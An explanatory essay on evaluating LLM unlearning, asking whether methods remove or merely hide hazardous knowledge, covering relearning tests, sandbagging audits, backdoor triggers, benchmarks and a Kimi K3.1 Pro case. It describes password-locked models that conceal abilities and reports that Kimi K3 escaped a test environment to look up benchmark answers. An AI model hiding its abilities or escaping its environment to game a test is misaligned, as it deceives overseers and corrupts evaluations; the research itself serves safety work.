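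Further training on correct answers was very effective. On coding, mathematics and finding faults in code, 4 examples worked nearly as well as 512. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because a single-letter answer carries so little information. If a handful of examples fails to restore accuracy on WMDP, which is all multiple choice, it could be because there were too few. When the examples came from a less capable model, the locked model improved but often stayed well below its performance with the password.

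When Greenblatt and colleagues had no correct examples and could only reward good attempts, success depended on whether the locked model ever produced a good attempt. In mathematics, where the weak model was very poor, the locked model rarely did.

The value of a control can be put in numbers. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a method hid some knowledge or removed it, and uses a search that never gives false alarms. If the search finds hidden knowledge 90% of the time, then after a failure the chance that the knowledge is still there is

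$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}\approx 9\%.$$

If the search finds it only 30% of the time, the chance is 41%, and the failure has hardly told the tester anything.

But a search's power depends on how the knowledge is hidden. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used two kinds of control from *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study of elicitation methods by Hofstätter and colleagues. One kind is password-locked. The other is circuit-broken, which means that its suppression works on activations in the way Circuit Breakers does. These are the accuracies that three tests reached on versions of one Mistral model:

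| Test | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five answered questions in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Further training of all weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 0% |

The test that works best on one model works poorly on the other. Someone who had tried further training only on the circuit-broken model would be far too confident in it as a test. These results also differ from those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who easily unlocked password-locked models with further training, so even two controls of the same kind can differ a lot. The circuit-broken model is probably the better guide for an unlearning method like RMU, because circuit breaking and RMU both disturb activations.

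Greenblatt and colleagues point out other ways a control can mislead. They trained some small models to be locked from the start, and these took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. A control made by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to unlock than a model that learned to hide something earlier in training. They also consider their models a poor fit for testing prompt attacks, because they did not try to harden the models against them.

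A test can also give false alarms, which a known-suppression control can't reveal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means concealing abilities during a test, and the paper warns that shallow unlearning could cause it by accident. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they saw a password. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

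After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless ones. Once it could train the models, one correct example of a task was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on examples from other tasks didn't even restore performance reliably.

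## What does further training reveal?

When further training restores a treated model's accuracy on hazard questions, the knowledge may have stayed in the weights, or the training may have taught it again. The score can be the same in both cases, so until the tester has ruled out new learning, it is weak evidence that the knowledge remained.

When further training brings back a suppressed behaviour, the model might have relearned it from the new data. Łucki and colleagues ruled this out by training on ten examples that contained no hazardous material. Deeb and Roger turned the same idea into a general test. They retrain a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then check whether it recovers others that can't be guessed from them.

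### Training on some facts and testing on others

They start with a list of facts that a method is supposed to remove and split it at random into two sets, T and V. The test then has four steps:

1. Apply the unlearning method to all the facts, in both T and V.
2. Train the treated model on questions about T.
3. Test it on V, without any training on V.
4. Put the original model through steps 2 and 3 for comparison.

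If the method merely stopped the model from answering questions on a whole subject, training it to answer questions about T should also make it answer questions about V again.

This works only if a model can't infer the facts in V from those in T. Suppose V asks when the World Health Organization was founded, and T includes the fact that it marked its 50th anniversary in 1998. A model could work out 1948 from T, so its right answer would not show that the date was still in its weights. Deeb and Roger therefore looked for facts that are nearly independent of one another, so that a right answer about V has to come from information already in the weights. Accuracy on V is then a practical stand-in for the mutual information in their definition of removal.

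Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts:

- Years: major events of the 20th century and their dates
- MMLU: general-knowledge questions, grouped into categories that overlap as little as possible
- WMDP-Deduped: the filtered version of the hazard questions
- Random Birthdays: invented people with random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning

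Each run trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. The three main unlearning methods were RMU; gradient difference, which makes the target text less probable while continuing ordinary training on other text; and random incorrect answers, which trains the model on wrong answers to each question. The unlearning text was plain sentences but the test questions were multiple choice, so a method couldn't do well by disrupting only one format. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that the model's accuracy fell by no more than 5% on material it should retain.

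They report the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{treated model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}.$$

If the treated model reaches 72% and the original 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. But a model with none of the tested knowledge would still get about 25% on four-choice questions by guessing, for a recovery rate of $25/80\approx 31\%$. Subtracting 25 points from both scores, which Deeb and Roger don't do, lowers the recovery rate from 90% to $47/55\approx 85\%$.

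For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, and the researchers kept the learning rate that gave the best score on V, which slightly inflates the results. But the same kind of search with a model that had never seen the random birthdays gave a best score of 31.2%, so selection alone can't explain a return to nearly the original accuracy.

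Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years facts until the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%. Training on T still brought back most of the dates in V, so RMU had not erased them.

They also checked that the test finds knowledge they knew was still in the model. Training on T might undo suppression of a whole subject but not suppression of facts about particular people. To create the second, harder case, they taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so the first half still held every birthday. They required the method to preserve other birthdays from the same generator, so it had to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general.

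After unlearning, the model got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of the others. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. Because these facts were known to be hidden rather than removed, the result is good evidence that the test works, though for only one artificial way of hiding facts. Deeb and Roger accept that the test might still miss a method that hid every fact in a different part of the model.

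### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

The unlearning methods looked much more effective on Random Birthdays. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answers were both below 35%. If the original model gets nearly every birthday right, those two rates are close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would score. The same two methods had left at least 88% of the accuracy in place for facts from pretraining.

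Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found in their small models. A famous war appears in many documents throughout pretraining, but the model learned the birthdays in a short period of fine-tuning at the end. An unlearning method may only have to undo that fine-tuning. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single set of invented facts.

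TOFU is built the same way, since researchers teach a model about fictitious authors shortly before applying a method to remove that knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish "untraining", which undoes the effect of particular examples, from unlearning, which removes a whole concept or ability. They class TOFU as closer to untraining and WMDP as unlearning. On TOFU, most of the methods they tried barely changed the model's internals, which could be all that untraining requires.

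Invented facts have one big advantage, since anyone can train a control model without them. But a method that removes them may still fail to remove hazardous biology that the model learned in pretraining.

### Text that doesn't contain the answers

Deeb and Roger's tester has a large share of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used material only loosely related to the forgotten facts. They applied five unlearning methods to WMDP, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable. Then they chose 15 of the benchmark's questions, found public articles on the same topics, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure none of it directly answered a test question.

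The models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the options, and a judge model scored their answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2, close to the original model's, after further training on the background paragraphs.

The scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. A model treated with gradient ascent often writes broken text, which scores low whatever the model knows. Training on any clear prose may repair its writing and so raise its score. The judge also rewards relevance, so a fluent answer built from general biology could score fairly well. Giving the same training to a model that had never learned the material would have shown how much of the rise came from these effects. The result also depends on the question format, since RMU models recovered on multiple-choice questions but not on sentence completion.

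A toy experiment in the same paper gives cleaner evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Finally, they trained it on pieces of the lists that stopped at "Anthony", so this text never included "Mark". When the original lists contained the pair seven times, the model produced it again in 100% of tests after 17 steps. With three repetitions the figure was 23%, and with one it was 0%. So a relearning test can miss something that the model learned only weakly.

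The choice of training text also matters, though researchers disagree about why. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR with three grades of relearning text. For WMDP, these are the background paragraphs from the earlier study, general college biology, and lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. BLUR's results suggested that closely related text brings back more of the suppressed behaviour.

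Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with that conclusion. The three sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when training stopped. When the team gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best score each reached at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, lorem ipsum did about as well as text about Harry Potter.

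Training on lorem ipsum can't teach a model about Harry Potter. But the score measured how much the wording of a model's answers overlapped with the original model's, so it could rise somewhat just because the model had gone back to writing normal sentences.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues think the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. On TOFU, they tried to recover authors' full names with two training sets. One asked other questions about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors in almost the same wording. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one text into the other:

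$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit, and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 0.75. The questions about other authors' names scored 0.45 against the target questions, and the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

For all three unlearning methods tested, training on questions with similar wording brought back more names than training on questions about the same authors. This is surprising, because the questions about the same authors often contain the names the model was meant to recover. In one case, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on those questions recovered no names, while a little training on the similarly worded questions restored the names. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, which may exaggerate the effect. Even so, a tester who trains the model only on text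 about the right subject could miss knowledge that text in the right form would bring back.

A little calculus shows how training on one text can revive another. Write $L_x$ for the loss on a training text $x$ and $L_z$ for the loss on a forgotten answer $z$. Each loss has a gradient, a list of how much the loss changes with each weight. One training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on $z$ by about

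$$\Delta L_z\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_x\cdot\nabla L_z.$$

Suppose the model has two weights, the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and $\eta$ is 0.1. The loss on the forgotten answer falls by about $0.1\times 3=0.3$, which makes the answer more probable even though it wasn't in the training text. If the second gradient were (1, −2), the loss would hardly change. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes this kind of mechanism for models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but its theory doesn't cover RMU.

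The formula applies to any model, including one that never learned the answer. But if neither the weights nor the training text contains the right answer, nothing in training favours it over a similar wrong one, and both may become more probable. Only consistent success with the right answers is evidence of stored knowledge.

### Can anything predict recovery?

Ataee and Triantafillou ran the same relearning test on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each treated with a different method. They trained each version on 50 documents from the forget set for about 60 steps. For seven of them, the table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and accuracy on most of MMLU before the relearning. The original model scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on MMLU.

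| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |

The RMU model regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost. It answered about 465 more questions correctly, and although a few of those gains may be new learning, 50 documents are unlikely to have taught it so many answers. The first five models also started anywhere from 27% to 64% and all finished within about one percentage point of the original. If the training were teaching them biology from scratch, there would be no reason for them all to finish so close to the original's score.

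Gradient ascent and gradient difference resisted relearning, but only because they had wrecked the model. Both were down to guessing on general knowledge.

Ataee and Triantafillou wanted to know whether a look inside the model could predict how much would come back. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculate how sensitive the loss on a set of texts $C$ is to a small change in that weight:

$$F_i=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

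They measure these sensitivities before and after unlearning, treat each list as a vector, and report the distance between the two as a percentage of the first vector's length. If a model had two weights and its sensitivities went from (3, 4) to (3, 3), the distance would be 1 and the original length 5, so the shift would be 20%. RMU's shift on the hazardous text was 7%.

Across the 11 models, larger shifts went with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Much of that correlation comes from three models that the unlearning had barely changed, which had lost almost no accuracy and so had almost none to regain. Among the first five models in the table, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.3. DPO had the largest shift of the five and the smallest recovery.

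The fall in accuracy is a better predictor of recovery. Averaged over biology and cyber questions, RMU lost 27.6 points and regained 27.4, while DPO lost 5.3 and regained 5.9. Models that still worked regained about as much as they had lost. The MMLU scores were enough to identify the models that didn't work.

The internal measurements don't save much time either. A full evaluation took two to three hours for each of the smaller models, while an unlearning run of 500 steps took 10 to 15 minutes. The relearning run should therefore have been quicker than the measurements meant to predict its result.

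### Comparing with a model that never learned

When the training text could contain the answers, or when the answers follow a pattern, a tester needs to give the same training to a control model from which the answers are known to have been removed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *PrivUn* for personal details such as email addresses.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose archive a US regulator made public. Then they applied 19 unlearning methods to a fifth of the personal details. As a control, they fine-tuned the same starting model on the news articles alone. Finally, they trained each model on 50 examples and asked it for the details. The table gives the share each model got right. The last column scores its answers to questions about the news, which it was supposed to remember.

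| Model | Before further training | After further training | Passes through the examples | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 3 | 27.4 |
| Control, without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 3 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 3 | 23.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 10 | 26.7 |
| DPO | 0% | 66.0% | 10 | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 10 | 8.4 |

Before further training, all four treated models look like the control. After the same amount of further training, the NPO model is at 57% and the control at 13%, so most of what the NPO model recovered must have been in its weights. The comparison is necessary because even the control reaches 13%. Some work email addresses follow a pattern, and the control started from an ordinary pretrained Llama, whose pretraining data may have included part of the archive.

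The RMU model ended up not far above the control. This could be because the behaviour was removed, or because general damage slowed relearning. The model's news score fell by more than two thirds, which points to such damage. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, because the RMU model had ten passes through the examples and the control had three.

A single score after a single amount of training can mislead in any case. It is better to plot accuracy against training steps for both models and look at the gap between the curves. In an invented example:

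| Training steps | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 25% | 55% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| Control | 25% | 26% | 32% | 48% | 63% |
| Gap, in points | 0 | 29 | 30 | 16 | 3 |

The two models look alike in tests at the start and end of further training, so only tests in between show the treated model's head start.

For hazardous biology, the best controls so far are the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list based on WMDP's biology papers. This removed about 8% of the main training text. The filtered and unfiltered models are otherwise alike, and few others can make such a comparison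 at this size.

Further training on Wikipedia text quickly restored the accuracy on hazard questions of the unfiltered model treated with Circuit Breakers, but didn't change the filtered models' accuracy. This text contains little information about biological weapons, so the difference is what one would expect if Circuit Breakers had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the models from learning it.

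In a harder test, the filtered models were trained on the hazardous papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They resisted this training far longer than models with earlier defences, which people could usually undo within a few hundred steps. Relearning took longer because the filtered models had to start nearly from nothing.

These models have limits as controls. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the public WMDP biology questions, only slightly above the 46% from always picking the longest answer. They therefore relied on 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, and on 1,076 that they asked without showing the options. Changes to the activations still raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice set, but not on the questions without options. The researchers suspect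 that the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests.

The filters were also deliberately broad, so they removed some harmless biology. A treated model that had lost only the hazardous part might therefore relearn it faster than the control, because it would have more ordinary biology to build on. The 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient attacker with good data could do.

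### Slow relearning, training budgets and skills

A developer can make a model slow to relearn without removing anything. RepNoise, for instance, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make harmful fine-tuning harder. When Deeb and Roger first tested a RepNoise model supplied by its developers, they tried many more learning rates and training lengths than usual. With the best settings, the model did as well on V as the untreated one. A tester who had tried only one or two settings might have missed this.

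Slow relearning can also arise by accident. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network trained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on a version with some of the rules deleted. The network needed more steps to relearn the deleted rules the longer it was fine-tuned. The slowdown began while a linear probe could still read the rules from the activations almost perfectly. At least at first, relearning slowed because the rules were more strongly suppressed. Fine-tuning kept making them less probable, and later training had to undo all of that before they appeared in the output.

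Yoon, Hong and colleagues propose a defence that rewords the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. The treated model then recovers much less of the forgotten material when they train it on harmless text. We can't tell from their recovery results alone whether the method removes more of that material or only suppresses it across more wordings.

More training isn't always a stronger test. In one of Hu, Fu and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, recovery fell when training went past 40 steps, probably because the model began to fit the new text instead. Ataee and Triantafillou used the same fixed setting for every model, which is fair for comparing methods but doesn't show how much a better-tuned attempt would recover.

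Skills are the hardest problem because practice on one programming exercise helps with another, whereas the dates of two events can be independent. Even a model that has never programmed will get better at half of a set of exercises after training on the other half. Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding, so their 88% result applies to separate pieces of knowledge. For an ability, a tester has to compare how fast the treated model and a control learn it, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean and arithmetic.

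## When is suppression good enough?

Further training brings back most of what unlearning methods hide, but only for someone who can train the model. Most users of a commercial chatbot can only send it text and read the replies. If none of their prompts bring out a hazardous answer, it makes no practical difference to them whether the weights still contain the knowledge behind it. In that case, a developer that insists on removal may damage useful knowledge without making the model safer.

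### Users who see only outputs

Li and colleagues assumed this kind of access when they released WMDP, and Liu and colleagues assumed it for ECO, a filter that doesn't change the model's weights. Some evidence supports them. Che and colleagues' prompt tests recovered almost nothing from the model treated with representation rerouting, though tampering restored most of its lost accuracy. If users can't find much better prompts than the ones tested, suppression gave that model's developer almost all the benefit of removal.

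The assumption fails if the developer sells fine-tuning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists proprietary models that customers can fine-tune among those at risk from relearning. Screening customers' data for dangerous text wouldn't solve the problem, since Łucki and colleagues restored the suppressed knowledge in an RMU model using ten examples that contained nothing hazardous. A provider could instead repeat the suppression after each customer's training, before anyone uses the model, as Li and colleagues proposed. But the provider would have to test every customised model again, and the repeated suppression might also affect knowledge the customer had paid to add, such as a vaccine company's virology.

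Weights can also leak. A thief gets full access to a model whose developer expected attackers to send only prompts, and the developer can't improve the stolen copy. If the chance of theft were 2% a year, it would be about 10% over five years. How much that matters depends on whether the stolen model would still be more useful to an attacker than whatever is freely available by then.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, predicts that suppression will stop casual requests but not an attacker who searches systematically for a prompt that works. It compares standard tests of unlearning to checking that a lock is engaged without trying to pick it. Still, the provider of a closed model can block a new attack and ban the accounts that use it, so a successful prompt may not work for long.

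### Knowledge that is hard to separate

Sometimes nobody can say what a developer should remove. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost everything it learned about security exploits might still build one from basic programming concepts. A forget set could prevent that only if it included ordinary programming.

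Removing a dangerous answer also achieves less when the model reasons well enough to work it out again. Suppose the answer follows from harmless facts in three steps, and a developer removes the answer but leaves the facts. A model that gets each step right half the time will reach the answer in $0.5^3\approx 13\%$ of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will reach it in $0.95^3\approx 86\%$.

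A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information about biological threats when a prompt supplied it. An agent with web access may be able to find the documents itself. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

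Removal can make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of software vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them, and that safety guardrails may depend on some of the knowledge developers want to remove. Security professionals also need knowledge of vulnerabilities. A developer can lift suppression for vetted users, but after removal it would need a second model for them.

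These are good arguments against demanding the removal of a broad ability, but they are much weaker for a detail that can't be guessed, such as a quantity researchers found by trial and error. If a model has lost that detail, an attacker must find the document that contains it or repeat the experiments. Similarly, Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data.

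Reconstruction also defeats some kinds of suppression. If a method only makes a stored answer unlikely, the model may still reach that answer by reasoning. An output filter can catch a dangerous answer whether the model retrieved it or worked it out.

### Suppression as one barrier among several

A closed service can combine suppression with other defences. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of hazardous requests, the treated model answers 20% of those that reach it, and an output filter misses 30% of the answers. If the three fail independently, the chance that a request succeeds is

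$$0.1\times 0.2\times 0.3=0.006,$$

or 0.6%. They probably don't fail independently, because a disguise that fools one may well fool the others. If the same disguises defeat all three, the chance could be as high as 10%.

Even at a success rate of 0.6% per attempt, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a $1-0.994^{500}\approx 95\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that bans the attacker after 20 attempts cuts this to about 11%. Someone who has downloaded the weights can switch off the filters and try as often as they like, leaving only the model itself as a barrier.

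*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* matches the defence to the threat and the attacker's access. For copyrighted text, it accepts suppression, because the usual complaint is that a user can get the model to reproduce the text. For personal data, it asks for weaker traces of the data inside the model, since attackers can use outputs to infer what a model has memorised. It requires true forgetting for hazardous knowledge and for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data and activates with a secret trigger. The attacker already knows the trigger, so keeping the weights private doesn't stop them from using the backdoor.

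Requiring true forgetting of hazardous knowledge in every setting is too strict. The survey concludes that no method reliably achieves it, and argues elsewhere that a defence should match the attacker's access, which is very limited for a chatbot user. The survey also overstates the benefit of true forgetting by calling it a defence against all attackers, because an attacker with the weights and suitable text can start teaching a model hazardous biology that it was never trained on.

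An attacker can undo even removal, but it takes as much work as teaching the ability to a model that never had it. Suppression can take far less work to undo if the attacker has the weights, as it did with RMU. An attacker who can only prompt the model has to find a prompt that works. In either case, once getting an answer out of the model is harder than finding it elsewhere, a stronger barrier adds little.

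### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, it had to decide how strong a barrier to build because it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that a developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once copies are widely distributed.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which covers the company's work on hacking more fully, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. It removed both and kept the general coding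 tasks.

Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code the attacker chooses. The last column of the table converts Constantin's four reported scores into tasks out of 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
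| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The 90.5% and 81% scores come from two versions that were trained differently, so they don't show a finished model losing an ability. The gap between them may also be only two tasks. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, and if the test has fewer than 200 tasks, its size must be a multiple of 21, most likely 21 itself. If the cuts had no effect and the versions differed on only those two tasks, the uncut version would do better on both by chance a quarter of the time.

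With 21 tasks, it isn't clear that removing the data had any effect, though Maier calls the effect "measurable but limited". The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and the released model is much too large to be luck.

At face value, the released model kept most of the improvement over K3:

$$\frac{81.0-33.3}{90.5-33.3}=\frac{47.7}{57.2}\approx 83\%.$$

This is good evidence that a model can become much better at exploiting software without the security material that Moonshot cut. It fits the argument that harmful abilities can develop from harmless ones. But Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned whatever its own training data contained about security, so the result doesn't show what filtering from the beginning would achieve.

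The scores also don't fit neatly into suppression or removal. The released model never saw the material Moonshot cut from the new training, so it wasn't trained to hide that material, yet it still had most of the ability. We also can't tell from the two scores how much security training someone with the weights would have to add to make up the difference. The model scored 81% in Moonshot's set-up, and an attacker with better tools might get more out of it.

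Moonshot defends the release on other grounds. It aims not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it ranks K3.1 Pro below proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Since released weights can't be recalled, it makes sense to ask how much they add to what attackers already have. But attackers can use an open model without filters or bans, so they may still find it more useful than a proprietary model with a higher score.

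How K3.1 Pro compares with other open models depends on the test. If Moonshot's test has 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro is one task behind DeepSeek's model. On a hacking index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 64% and a version of the same DeepSeek model scored 57%, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. K3 scored 41%.

A relative standard also loosens as models improve. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers found that K3 outperformed June's best open model at hacking. K3 scored 32% on NIST's exploit test, which differs from Moonshot's. Three months later, Moonshot could release a model that solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's own test as K3 did and still describe it as behind the frontier.

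### The claim each setting needs

What a developer needs to establish depends on what attackers can do with the model and on what the developer has promised.

| Setting | What an attacker can do | Claim the developer needs to support |
|---|---|---|
| Closed chatbot | Send many prompts | The behaviour stays hidden from a determined prompt search, within the number of attempts the service allows |
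| Closed chatbot that reads files or searches the web | Supply hazardous documents or get the model to find them | The service doesn't help with the hazardous task even when the prompt contains the information |
| Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Train the model on chosen data, then send prompts | The behaviour stays hidden after customers' training, including training on harmless data |
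| Closed model with fuller access for vetted specialists | Pose as a specialist or steal an account | The behaviour stays hidden from everyone else, and the vetting is hard to get round |
| Downloadable weights | Change the weights, switch off filters and try without limit | Restoring the ability costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it, or the release adds little to what attackers already have |
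| Model trained on data that an attacker may have poisoned | Use a trigger that only the attacker knows | The planted behaviour is gone, even for someone who knows the trigger |
| Promise to delete a person's data | Anything; the promise applies even if nobody attacks | The model matches one trained without the data, within a stated tolerance |

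## What would a benchmark have to report before it could credit removal?

A developer that publishes a model's weights, or promises to delete somebody's data, may have to show that a method removed material from the model. Removal means that the resulting model matches one that never learned the material, so a benchmark can provide evidence of removal only if it includes such a model, or a good substitute, for comparison.

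### Which benchmarks have a reference model

Yoon and colleagues reviewed four benchmarks that researchers commonly use for unlearning. TOFU and MUSE have a retrained reference, while RWKU and WMDP don't.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | When it learned this | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Up to 20 of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuning | Retrained reference |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning | Retrained reference, used directly only for privacy |
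| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | Pretraining | The original model |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Pretraining | The original model and the score from guessing |

TOFU and MUSE can include a reference because the model learns the target material in a short fine-tuning run, which researchers can repeat from the same pretrained model without the forget set. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added this recently are easier to remove, so the benchmarks with a proper reference probably test the easier problem.

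For TOFU, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent the authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They measure what a model knows by its truth ratio. For a question $q$ with a reworded right answer $\tilde a$ and five similar wrong answers $\hat a_i$, this is

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

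where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the powers make long and short answers comparable. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the right one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. A model that doesn't know the author should give ratios closer to 1.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the treated model's truth ratios on the forget set with the reference's. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and calculates a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. This p-value is TOFU's "forget quality", and a high value counts as good forgetting. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) describes any value above 0.05 as successful unlearning.

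A test can fail to find a difference because it has too little data. With $n$ questions, the gap has to exceed about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ for the p-value to fall below 0.05. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions, so a gap of up to 0.30 passes. Its largest has 400, which lowers the limit to about 0.10. In one of Maini and colleagues' illustrations, the test gave a p-value of 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and Phi, two quite different models that had learned about the same authors.

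None of the four unlearning methods tested in the TOFU paper passed even the lenient 40-question version of the benchmark. With larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality but became far less useful. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score also depends heavily on whether researchers use the original answers or reworded ones. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU without the reference model and only check whether the model stops giving the right answers.

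MUSE has a reference too, but treats lower scores as better on two of its three measures of forgetting. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, check whether a model can continue a forgotten text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The last measure is

$$\text{privacy leakage}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{treated}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

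AUC here is the chance that a random article from the forget set is harder for the model to predict than a random article it wasn't trained on. The reference model was trained on neither, and its AUC is 0.47. The original model predicts its training articles so well that its AUC is almost 0, which gives a leakage of about −100%. A positive leakage means that the forgotten articles have become suspiciously hard to predict.

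| Model | Knowledge of forgotten news | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of news it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
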